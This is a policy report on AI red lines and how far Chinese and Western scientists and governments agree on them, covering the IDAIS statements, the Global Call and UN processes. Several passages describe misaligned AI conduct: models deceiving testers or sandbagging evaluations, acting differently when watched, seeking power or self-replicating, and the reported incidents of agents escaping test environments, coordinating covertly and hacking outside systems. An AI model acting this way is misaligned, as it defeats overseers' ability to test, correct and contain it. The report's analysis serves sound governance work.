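# AI red lines as a possible point of agreement between China and the West

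## What is a red line for AI?

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, what capabilities it may have, or what people may use it for, and its proposers intend it to hold whatever the benefits of crossing it. Common examples are bans on systems that copy themselves without permission, on AI help with designing biological or nuclear weapons, and on letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear strike. Chinese and Western scientists have proposed such limits together since March 2024. In September 2025 campaigners at the United Nations asked governments to agree on a set of them by the end of 2026. A year later the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, made a similar appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and the two governments treat each other as rivals in AI, so a limit that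 both accepted would matter a good deal. It is much less clear whether the governments accept any of these limits or only some of their scientists do.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines to humanitarian law and arms control. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the claim that some risks call for prohibition, while most need only be managed. Societies tolerate some road deaths while spending money to reduce them, for example, but nobody proposes an acceptable number of nerve gas attacks. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (the Global Call), an open letter of September 2025, similarly define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances".

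A red line for AI is hard to write because it allows no exceptions and so has to be right in advance. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors look for three properties in a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be an obvious and severe harm, and the line should apply in the same way everywhere and at all times. They concede that several lines on their own list fall short. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is difficult to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the asker's intentions and existing knowledge. A ban on discrimination is hard to apply uniformly because countries protect different groups. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international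 organisations, includes red lines among the ways to reduce AI risk, but also notes difficulties with consensus and enforcement.

Most of the proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's law SB 53 sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used to train a model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a World Internet Conference report led by Chinese and British experts, defines frontier AI by capability instead and sets no figure.

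One fear about such models is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Another is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. Researchers measure uplift by comparing the results of volunteers who do a task with the AI and others who do it with only, say, the internet. The uplift that worries governments most is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

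### Use, behaviour and capability

A red line on the use of AI restricts what people may do with it. Under a ban on mass surveillance, for example, a city may own cameras and software capable of tracking every resident, as long as it does not use them to do so. Governments enforce such limits much as they enforce other rules on human conduct, mostly by punishing offenders afterwards.

A limit on behaviour applies to the AI system itself, and the developer has a duty to ensure that the system meets it. Russell and his co-authors give the example of an AI agent that must not spy through webcams, even to help with a legitimate request from its user. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, writing from Beijing, also want red lines to constrain both advanced AI and the people and organisations behind it.

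A limit on capability is stricter still, since it forbids an ability even if it is never used. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains limits on both capability and behaviour. Scientists agreed on it in Beijing at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western researchers. Its red line on replication limits capability, saying that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance. Its red line on power-seeking limits behaviour, saying that no system "should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A model that could copy itself onto another server but never has would already cross the replication line, though it would not if the wording were "should not copy itself".

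Many writers do not separate behaviours from capabilities. The organisers of the Global Call sort their examples into uses and behaviours, but they describe behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", and one of their behavioural examples would forbid systems "capable of replicating" without authorisation. The distinction would matter more in an agreement than in everyday talk, because the wording determines when anyone can detect a breach and how burdensome compliance is. A developer can test for a capability before releasing a model, whereas a forbidden use can be detected only once somebody attempts it. Behaviour falls somewhere between, because a test can catch a system misbehaving but a clean result does not prove that it never will. However, capability limits probably sacrifice the most benefits, since the knowledge needed to design a pathogen overlaps with the knowledge needed to design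 a vaccine.

Lawmakers have so far preferred limits on use. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the laws, guidelines, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, India, Japan and Brazil. It identifies 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI: 90 on what people do with a system, 24 on what a system can do, and 13 on harmful results, however they come about. It has no separate category for a system's behaviour. About half of the prohibitions on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capability. The study includes only jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China, so the count doesn't show what either government would accept. It does suggest that anyone who wants a treaty on capabilities will find little existing law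 to copy.

### Red lines and risk thresholds

Suppose a lorry weighing twelve tonnes comes to an old bridge with a ten-tonne limit. The driver can unload two tonnes and cross, because the limit concerns a danger that the driver can reduce. The rule against driving through a crowd of pedestrians to save time is different, because doing so would be unacceptable whatever the lorry carried and however urgent the delivery.

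An intolerable-risk threshold is the level at which a developer or government says that a model's risk is unacceptable unless someone reduces it. Companies promised to set such thresholds in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), made at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, which include the condition "unless adequately mitigated". A red line has no such exception. An early-warning threshold, called a "yellow line" in some Chinese work, is set lower and calls for more safeguards before a model comes near a red line. Developers often write their thresholds as if-then commitments. For example, if a model proves able to give novices meaningful help with a weapon, the company tightens security and monitors use more closely.

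In practice, red lines and thresholds overlap. A threshold that requires developers to reduce a risk before proceeding works like a red line when nobody knows how to reduce it. Many red lines also depend on a threshold. The Beijing scientists opposed AI that would "substantially increase" someone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, which leaves open how much is substantial. Jackson and colleagues make the same complaint about "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in company policies. They say it identifies the right danger but gives no quantity that a regulator could enforce consistently. SB 53 does give numbers, counting a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But those numbers measure the harm, and someone still has to judge how much help from a model would make such a harm likely.

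People also use the terms loosely. At the Seoul summit, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, described red lines as risks that "may be intolerable to the international community", which is close to the language of thresholds. Two proposals from 2026 are similarly ambiguous. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) reports a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on common capability limits and stay below them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), backed by civil-society groups, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, "until it can be done safely". Both limits would lapse once developers met a condition, so strictly they are closer to thresholds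 than to red lines, though if the condition is hard enough to meet, the practical effect could be the same for years.

### The main texts from 2023 to 2026

Scientists wrote several of the best-known red lines, but they cannot commit governments to them. IDAIS is an unofficial dialogue among experts, the kind diplomats call Track 2, where people can float ideas that an official could not. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023) reported the first IDAIS meeting, in October 2023. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* (IDAIS) lists three more up to July 2025, in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Venice meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024).

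Some texts are harder to classify as Chinese or Western. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers safety research priorities and lists people from Fudan University and Huawei, but Singapore organised the meeting that produced it. The World Internet Conference report has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, but states that it represents no country's position.

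When officials meet, the public often learns what happened from readouts, the accounts that each government publishes of the meeting. These accounts can differ, so a point that appears in only one is weak evidence of an agreement.

The table covers the texts that matter most to whether China and the West can agree. Bengio and colleagues record both sets of company pledges, and AI Safety Connect reports the call by heads of state and government in September 2026.

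| Date | Text | Who made it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | IDAIS Oxford statement | Scientists | Nobody |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments | Nobody in law |
| March 2024 | IDAIS Beijing statement | Scientists | Nobody |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Companies (16 at first) | Nobody in law; voluntary pledge |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 governments and the EU | Nobody in law |
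| June 2024 | EU AI Act | EU governments and parliament | Those who supply or use AI in the EU |
| September 2024 | IDAIS Venice statement | Scientists | Nobody |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Governments | States that ratify it |
| November 2024 | Understanding that humans control the use of nuclear weapons | US and Chinese presidents | Nobody in law |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI safety pledges | 17 Chinese companies | Nobody in law; voluntary pledge |
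| July 2025 | IDAIS Shanghai statement | Scientists | Nobody |
| September 2025 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Campaigners, with prominent signatories | Nobody |
| May 2026 (meeting) | Singapore Consensus 2026 | Scientists, at Singapore's invitation | Nobody |
| September 2026 | Call for control of frontier AI models | More than 27 heads of state and government | Nobody in law |
| September 2026 | Statement on recursive self-improvement | Campaigners | Nobody |

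Both texts with legal force are European, and China took no part in negotiating either.

### Four tests of agreement

Two parties can sign the same text and interpret it differently. They can also agree completely but have no power to act. Four questions help to tell these cases apart.

1. Do the parties name the same danger? Lists differ even among people who work closely together. Experts at the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law, included human rights and justice among the areas that need red lines. The Global Call's workshops converged on six areas, and that was not one of them. Schwab and colleagues found that eight of the EU's binding prohibitions, including the one on scraping images of faces, have no place among those six.

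2. Do they put the limit in the same place? Schwab and colleagues found four versions of a rule against loss of control. Ethics texts in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously. The Australian state of New South Wales looks for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code of practice obliges developers in some circumstances not to proceed. No two of the four share a trigger, so a system could satisfy one and breach another.

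3. Have those with power to act committed themselves? A government can pass a law and a developer can stop a training run. A professor can do neither, however eminent. Commitments also vary in strength, from a ratified treaty down to a remark in a speech. Fauchet argues that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them, in which case even a sincere promise may not last once a rival declines to make it.

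4. Can anyone check? Verification is any means by which one party can find out whether another is keeping a commitment. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 56 percent contain nothing about who would notice a breach, and only about one in seven of the remainder name a monitor other than the party under regulation. States do sometimes bind themselves without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has one, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

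## What did Chinese and Western scientists agree at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai?

The red lines that scientists agreed in Beijing came out of IDAIS, a series of meetings that four computer scientists started in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The group has met four times since.

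| Meeting | Hosts | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Why AI needs registration, audits and red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | How to enforce them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive people |
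| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The scientists draft each statement with specialists in law and policy, and have often presented it to officials immediately afterwards. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account of the Beijing meeting, the participants spent the first day discussing research and possible regulation. On the second day, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers did not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm in a private meeting did not commit them to anything.

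In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels likens the meetings to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards to discuss nuclear weapons. He says Pugwash contributed to several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he is hardly neutral. But the signatories see their role similarly, and begin the Beijing statement by recalling that cooperation between scientists and governments "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe".

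At Oxford the scientists agreed on how red lines should work, but not yet on what the lines should be. Their statement, which appears in English and Chinese in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), has nineteen signatories. They wanted "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", along with every copy of it, and they asked governments to cooperate to ensure that such a shutdown was always possible. Before releasing a system, developers would have to satisfy regulators that it would not cross the lines. For the most advanced models, they would have to do this during training too. The Chinese version is firmer on this point, saying that developers "must" prove it to get the regulator's approval, where the English says they "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction".

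The Oxford signatories also asked governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives, and to monitor large data centres. They wrote down no red lines, but they listed their fears, including terrorists with AI-designed weapons and systems that escape human control. They also feared that "aligned" AI, meaning AI that does what its designers intend, could still destabilise or disempower existing institutions.

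### The five Beijing red lines

Five months later, the group set out five red lines in the IDAIS Beijing statement. Each is only a sentence or two long, so its meaning depends a good deal on individual words.

The red line on replication and improvement rules out AI systems that can make copies or better versions of themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". It covers building new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as making exact copies. On a strict reading, approval without assistance is not enough. If a company lets an AI agent run its servers and tells it to start more copies of itself whenever traffic rises, a human has approved the copying but no human helps with it, so the agent crosses the line. So does a model that trains its own successor overnight after a researcher has approved it. The signatories probably wanted a person involved throughout so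 that someone could always stop the copying. They do not say whose approval counts, so a thief who stole a model could approve and assist its copying just as its developer could.

The red line on power-seeking is the shortest and the vaguest. No system should act "to unduly increase its power and influence", which implies that some increases are acceptable. An agent that asks for a company credit card to book flights gains a little power, and nobody objects. One that gives itself administrator rights on a network it was only supposed to monitor has presumably gone too far. The signatories offer no test for the cases in between, so someone would have to decide whether "unduly" means more than the task required, more than the user authorised or more than the law allows. The line also covers only the system's own power. An AI system that helped a general seize a country on his orders would not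 cross it, even though the Oxford signatories had worried that obedient AI could harm institutions.

The signatories would forbid any AI system to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or to violate the international conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The word "design" doesn't cover other help with building a bomb, such as helping someone buy centrifuges or evade export controls. The organisers' own summary uses the broader word "building" instead. The two conventions close most of this gap for biological and chemical weapons because they also ban production and stockpiling, but nothing closes it for nuclear weapons.

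"Actors", on the other hand, is very broad, because the signatories make no exception for governments. Read literally, the red line would forbid an AI system that substantially helped an American or Chinese state laboratory design a better warhead. It is hard to imagine either government accepting that reading.

The cyberattack line applies to systems able to "autonomously execute" attacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". A model that writes malicious code for a human criminal, who then launches the attack, doesn't cross this line, however much damage follows. The signatories put no figure on "serious". Equivalent harm presumably includes shutting down a hospital but not defacing a website. Because the line concerns what a system is able to do, testers have to estimate the losses from a hypothetical attack.

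The fifth line, on deception, is much narrower than its title suggests. It applies only if an AI system can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how able, or how likely, it is to cross one of the other four lines. It does not prohibit lying to users or bluffing in a game.

The other four red lines depend on the one against deception, because a system that can deceive its testers makes the test evidence for all of them unreliable. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack will set it practice attacks and see whether it fails. Failure is good evidence only if the model was trying. A model that recognised the test could fail on purpose, and the developer would then release a system that had passed the test but had already crossed the line on cyberattacks. Similarly, a model might not seek power under observation but do so elsewhere,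 which is why it matters that the signatories wrote "likelihood" as well as "capability".

The word "consistently" makes this red line lenient. Some tolerance is unavoidable, because testers often misunderstand models and a single misunderstanding should not count as a violation. But a model that fooled its testers only once, on the test that decided its release, would not cross the line. The line is also hard to enforce, because the better a system is at deceiving people, the less evidence of deception they will have.

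All five lines limit what AI systems may do or be able to do. None directly forbids people to use AI for mass surveillance, for example, or to let it decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Zeng's slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, list "human redlines" alongside the AI ones. Zeng signed the Beijing statement, so he seems to be trying to complete the list rather than reject it. The signatories had called the list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at later meetings.

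### How the scientists wanted to enforce the lines

The Beijing signatories attached an enforcement plan that starts with domestic registration. Governments would immediately begin to register AI models, and the training runs that produce them, above some threshold of computing power or capability. They would then know who was building the most advanced systems on their territory and have some means of stopping a dangerous one from spreading. The signatories left others to set the threshold.

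National regulators would next align their requirements with a global standard. An international audit would assess whether each country's regulations, not its AI models, were good enough, and access to global markets would depend on the result. Similarly, in aviation, the United States does not let foreign airlines open new routes to it if their home country's safety authority falls short of international standards.

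Such a threat works best on countries whose AI companies need foreign customers. It would have less effect on a country with an enormous home market, and hardly any on a military project that sells nothing. These exceptions matter most for the United States and China. The signatories also call for international agreements with their own enforcement mechanisms, and for broad access to the benefits of AI, which might give poorer countries a reason to join, but they say little about what either would look like.

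Developers, rather than regulators, would carry the burden of proof. They would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that a model would not cross a line. The signatories mention empirical tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do this. Only tests were realistic for large AI models in 2024, and they are the weakest of the three, because it is much easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If developers had to meet this standard, some models would probably never appear. Russell, at least, accepted this, saying at Oxford, as CHAI reported, that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

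The signatories wanted tests for each red line to be ready before there was a meaningful risk of a model crossing it. To pay for the research, they called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The Oxford signatories had asked for the same share, and neither group explained why it should be a third.

The Beijing signatories dropped the demand made at Oxford that a system which crosses a line be shut down at once with all its copies. They want governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", but do not require governments to use them. Perhaps the group thought prevention more realistic, because no government can find and delete every copy of a model that a developer has published for anyone to download.

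### What Venice added

Six months later the group met again in Venice. The participants concentrated on enforcing the Beijing lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), another account from the organisers. The Venice statement from IDAIS sets out three mechanisms for doing so. The participants did not add a sixth line or define the vague terms in the first five.

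The Venice statement begins with emergency preparedness. Each state would empower a domestic authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. They would agree on a minimum set of measures, including model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires", which are warning signs chosen in advance to trigger a response. They would also write a global contingency plan. This would partly make up for the missing shutdown rule, since there would at least be a plan for what to do after a line had been crossed. The international body could later set verification standards, with loss of market access as one possible penalty. It is also the obvious candidate to run the international audit that the Beijing signatories wanted but had not assigned to anyone.

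The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, sets early-warning thresholds below the red lines. In biology, for example, a country might set the threshold at the point where a model can answer laboratory questions as well as a trained virologist. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that the model is safe, like those engineers make for designs in other dangerous industries. The state could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

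The signatories asked for safety cases because they thought testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model". They did not think a safety case was sufficient either, so they also proposed giving auditors access to a developer's staff, systems and records. After release, developers would keep monitoring the model, and automatic checks would shut it down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

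The third proposal is research on safety and verification, funded by many governments and philanthropists so that no single country controls it. Here the scientists went well beyond what they had agreed in Beijing. They wanted states to be able to check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to let a rival's inspectors obtain the details of its best model, so the signatories asked for "privacy-preserving" methods that could confirm a particular claim without revealing anything else. They suggested independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Most of this was still at the research stage in 2024, and the signatories wrote that it "may" or "eventually" could work.

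The two versions differ on research funding. In the IDAIS text, the funds should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, while in the version Gardels published, they should reach a third. They also differ on safety cases. The first calls for an analysis that would convince the scientific community that a design is safe, while under the second, developers would have to show "a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner". The second is easier to satisfy in one way, because it openly allows some remaining risk.

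The Venice text is worded less strongly than the Beijing one in places. The international community "should consider" setting up the three processes, and states "could" require expert approval. Futurism, a technology news site, complained that the statement was relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might come about. This is a little unfair, since the signatories refer readers to the Beijing list for the dangers. But that list does not specify how much help with a weapon is substantial or how much power is undue, and nobody can set an early-warning threshold properly without knowing that.

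### Shanghai and the move towards behaviour

When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they mainly discussed deception. In Beijing they had treated it as something AI systems might become able to do, but according to IDAIS, the Shanghai statement gives examples of systems that already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this sentence the main change, since earlier statements had described the risks as "largely in the future". Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so this is an insider's reading. It is only partly right, because the Oxford signatories had already complained in 2023 that people could easily bypass the safety filters on existing models. The concern that had shifted from future to present by 2025 was that AI systems might resist their own developers.

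The signatories ask for three things. Developers should give assurances of safety by evaluating their models rigorously, hiring people to attack them to find weaknesses, and monitoring them before and after release. Researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, rather than made safe at the end of development. The international community should establish "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

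The Shanghai requirement that red lines be "verifiable" combines the lines from Beijing with the checking from Venice. A limit that nobody can check would no longer qualify, so the rule against unduly seeking power would need a lot of work. The new red lines also focus more on what a system does. Concordia AI describes them as "behavioral", and the organisers speak of actions, whereas three of the five Beijing lines concern what a system is *able* to do. Under a Shanghai line, a model that could replicate itself but never did might no longer be in breach.

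The organisers do not explain the change. The signatories may have concluded that companies would never give up abilities with ordinary uses, such as finding flaws in software. But red lines on behaviour depend more on the model being honest during testing, and the signatories had just presented evidence against trusting it to be.

### London, 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Its statement, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) gives in full in both languages, is about people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and does not contain the phrase "red lines". Loss of control, the main worry at Shanghai nine months earlier, comes up only near the end, as one of the wider risks for which the trouble in cybersecurity "should serve as a warning".

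The signatories had become much more alarmed about the near future. They expected that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and they thought some damage was already likely. They also wrote that in two years the best AI systems had gone from performing well below biology experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, troubleshooting laboratory work and writing experimental protocols.

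For cyberattacks, the signatories of the London text propose capability thresholds that governments and developers would set together. A model that reached one would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay the release. The signatories consider voluntary commitments insufficient and want a "legal compact" to set these rules, which makes the text tougher than the company pledges of the time. The delays are "not necessarily permanent" and are meant to give people time to assess the risks and repair the weaknesses that a model has found. The proposal is therefore considerably weaker than the Beijing ban on systems able to carry out serious attacks by themselves.

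The change is even clearer in biology. Under the Beijing wording, no AI system should substantially help anyone design a weapon of mass destruction. The London signatories accept that systems with dangerous biological capabilities will exist, and ask developers to limit them to "validated users", such as researchers at vetted institutions, until better defences are in place. Developers cannot control who uses a model that anyone can download, so for these models the signatories recommend removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they admit that this will not last as a solution on its own. They also want governments to require custom DNA manufacturers to screen orders, which would catch some attackers regardless of which AI they had used.

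The London statement is more practical than its predecessors and less demanding of governments. It gives the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination, but each leading country would build its own capacity to test models, and there is no international audit of national rules. It targets "non-state actors", whom both governments have good reason to oppose, so it does not raise the awkward question of state weapons laboratories. It also drops the demand for a fixed share of research budgets and calls only for governments to "fund sustained safety research".

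Even so, the English and Chinese versions define those non-state actors differently. The English version describes them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese version describes them as actors without government authorisation. A private company that broke into foreign networks on a government's orders would seem to fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The difference may be no more than loose translation, as the two versions also give different figures for the sums at stake, with trillions of dollars in the English and hundreds of billions in the Chinese. In a treaty, though, negotiators would argue about whether the definition covered hackers for hire.

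In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, returned to part of the Venice programme outside IDAIS. With about 400 other scientists from 34 countries, they called for an international body to oversee standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they wrote after several models had escaped from poorly secured test environments and broken into outside systems. Their letter also called for developers to keep advanced models isolated from external networks at first, under independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not sign and regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures.

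## What does the Global Call ask of governments, and how has the UN responded?

The Global Call was a public campaign with a deadline, addressed directly to governments, whereas the IDAIS statements came out of small meetings of scientists. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI policy; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research centre at Berkeley that Stuart Russell founded.

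More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). They included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* reported that scientists working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had also signed. By mid-2026 the organisers counted over 300 people and 90 organisations. Signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the body that inspects chemical weapons stockpiles, and the actor Stephen Fry. A few hold elected office, such as Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's SB 53, but all the presidents and prime ministers on the list are former ones.

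The letter is under 200 words long. In its last sentence, the signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". This gave governments fifteen months. The closest precedent for such speed is the treaty banning landmines, which the organisers cite. Its supporters, who knew from the start what they wanted to ban, took fourteen months to get from a first conference in Ottawa to a signing ceremony in December 1997, and over a year more to bring the treaty into force.

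Elsewhere on the campaign's website, the organisers describe a much easier target for the end of 2026. By then, states could initiate a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing countries could issue a ministerial statement launching treaty talks. In both cases, negotiations would only be starting when, according to the letter, the red lines should already be in force, so an official who read both versions could reasonably wonder which deadline the campaign meant.

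### Ten examples but no fixed list

The Global Call does not specify what the red lines should be. Its organisers say the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, though they offer ten examples.

| Kind | Subject | What the organisers suggest prohibiting |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear weapons | Giving AI authority over launches or other critical command decisions |
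| Use | Autonomous weapons | Killing people without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Use | Surveillance | Social scoring and mass surveillance |
| Use | Impersonation | AI that passes for a human without telling users what it is |
| Use | Children | Generating child sexual abuse material; hidden or manipulative dealings with minors |
| Use | Persuasion | Manipulating large populations with AI that persuades better than human experts |
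| Behaviour | Cyberattacks | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying AI that helps to develop them |
| Behaviour | Self-replication | Developing or deploying AI able to copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination | Developing AI that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of it |

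The examples differ a good deal in strictness. The cyberattack example covers only "uncontrolled release", so a developer could build a model capable of blacking out a city and sell it to vetted customers. The weapons example covers deployment, so a developer could build such a system and keep it in the laboratory. On self-replication, the organisers cite the Beijing scientists but drop their requirement of human assistance.

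The example on termination is probably the most demanding. Read literally, it would rule out publishing any model that might escape human control, because nobody could shut down every downloaded copy. China would find that very hard to accept, since its diplomats promote open models at the UN.

The organisers had good reasons to leave the list open. People worried mainly about engineered pandemics and people worried mainly about police cameras could sign the same letter without accepting each other's priorities. A fixed list would also have given each government something to object to. The large military powers, for example, would have objected to the red line on autonomous weapons and might then have dismissed the rest. The definitions also need specialists. The organisers point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which in March 2026 began to list ways people could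 misuse AI to make chemical weapons.

People can sign the Call without agreeing on any particular red line. Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models for download, signed it even though a strict termination rule could make its business impossible. This was not inconsistent, because signing did not commit the company to that rule or any other. Three days after the launch, the physicist Anthony Aguirre told a meeting at the UN that the Call represented "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. He was right that the signatories agreed there should be red lines, but the letter doesn't show whether they agree on where to put them.

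Governments can use vague texts in the same way. The organisers note that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China was one of them, and its police still use their camera networks. The recommendation has no legal force and doesn't define when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, so adopting it committed governments to very little.

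An open list of red lines probably suited a campaign that needed attention, but it made the fifteen-month deadline harder to meet, because someone still had to write the list before governments could negotiate over it. The organisers began that work after the launch, holding six workshops in five countries in six months and talking to diplomats from over twenty countries. The participants converged on six areas of risk, but negotiators would still have to write a rule for each.

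### Who would enforce the lines

The organisers are more specific about enforcement, which they would divide between three levels. A binding treaty would harmonise the rules so that companies could not move to the country with the weakest ones. National governments would turn the treaty into domestic law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and punish violations severely. An international technical body would develop standard audits and check independently that systems from any company or country complied. The model for this body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites.

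The plan resembles the one from Venice but adds licences. It has the same weakness of needing the United States and China. The organisers answer that coalitions of middle powers have produced binding treaties without the largest military powers, as they did with landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017. But while a country that joined the landmine treaty could destroy its own landmines, most countries that joined a treaty on frontier AI would have no frontier developer to restrain. They could still bar non-compliant models from their markets, which would matter to American companies with customers in Europe, for example, but would do nothing about a model used only inside a company.

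Another of the organisers' precedents, the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, is less encouraging than they suggest. States set out to negotiate a binding convention, failed to agree on how much to ban, and settled for a non-binding declaration.

### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The organisers had outlined how governments could agree on red lines through the UN. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, would publish a brief on which red lines were technically clear and verifiable. Governments would endorse the first few at a summit in India in February 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all UN members, would then consult scientists, companies and civil society. It would list the red lines in an outcome document at its July meeting in Geneva.

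The panel could never have imposed such a list, because the General Assembly asked it for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can tell governments which limits are testable but not which to adopt. In September 2026 they published a brief about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), they described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The brief gives governments a reason to want a red line on loss of control, but it does not propose one.

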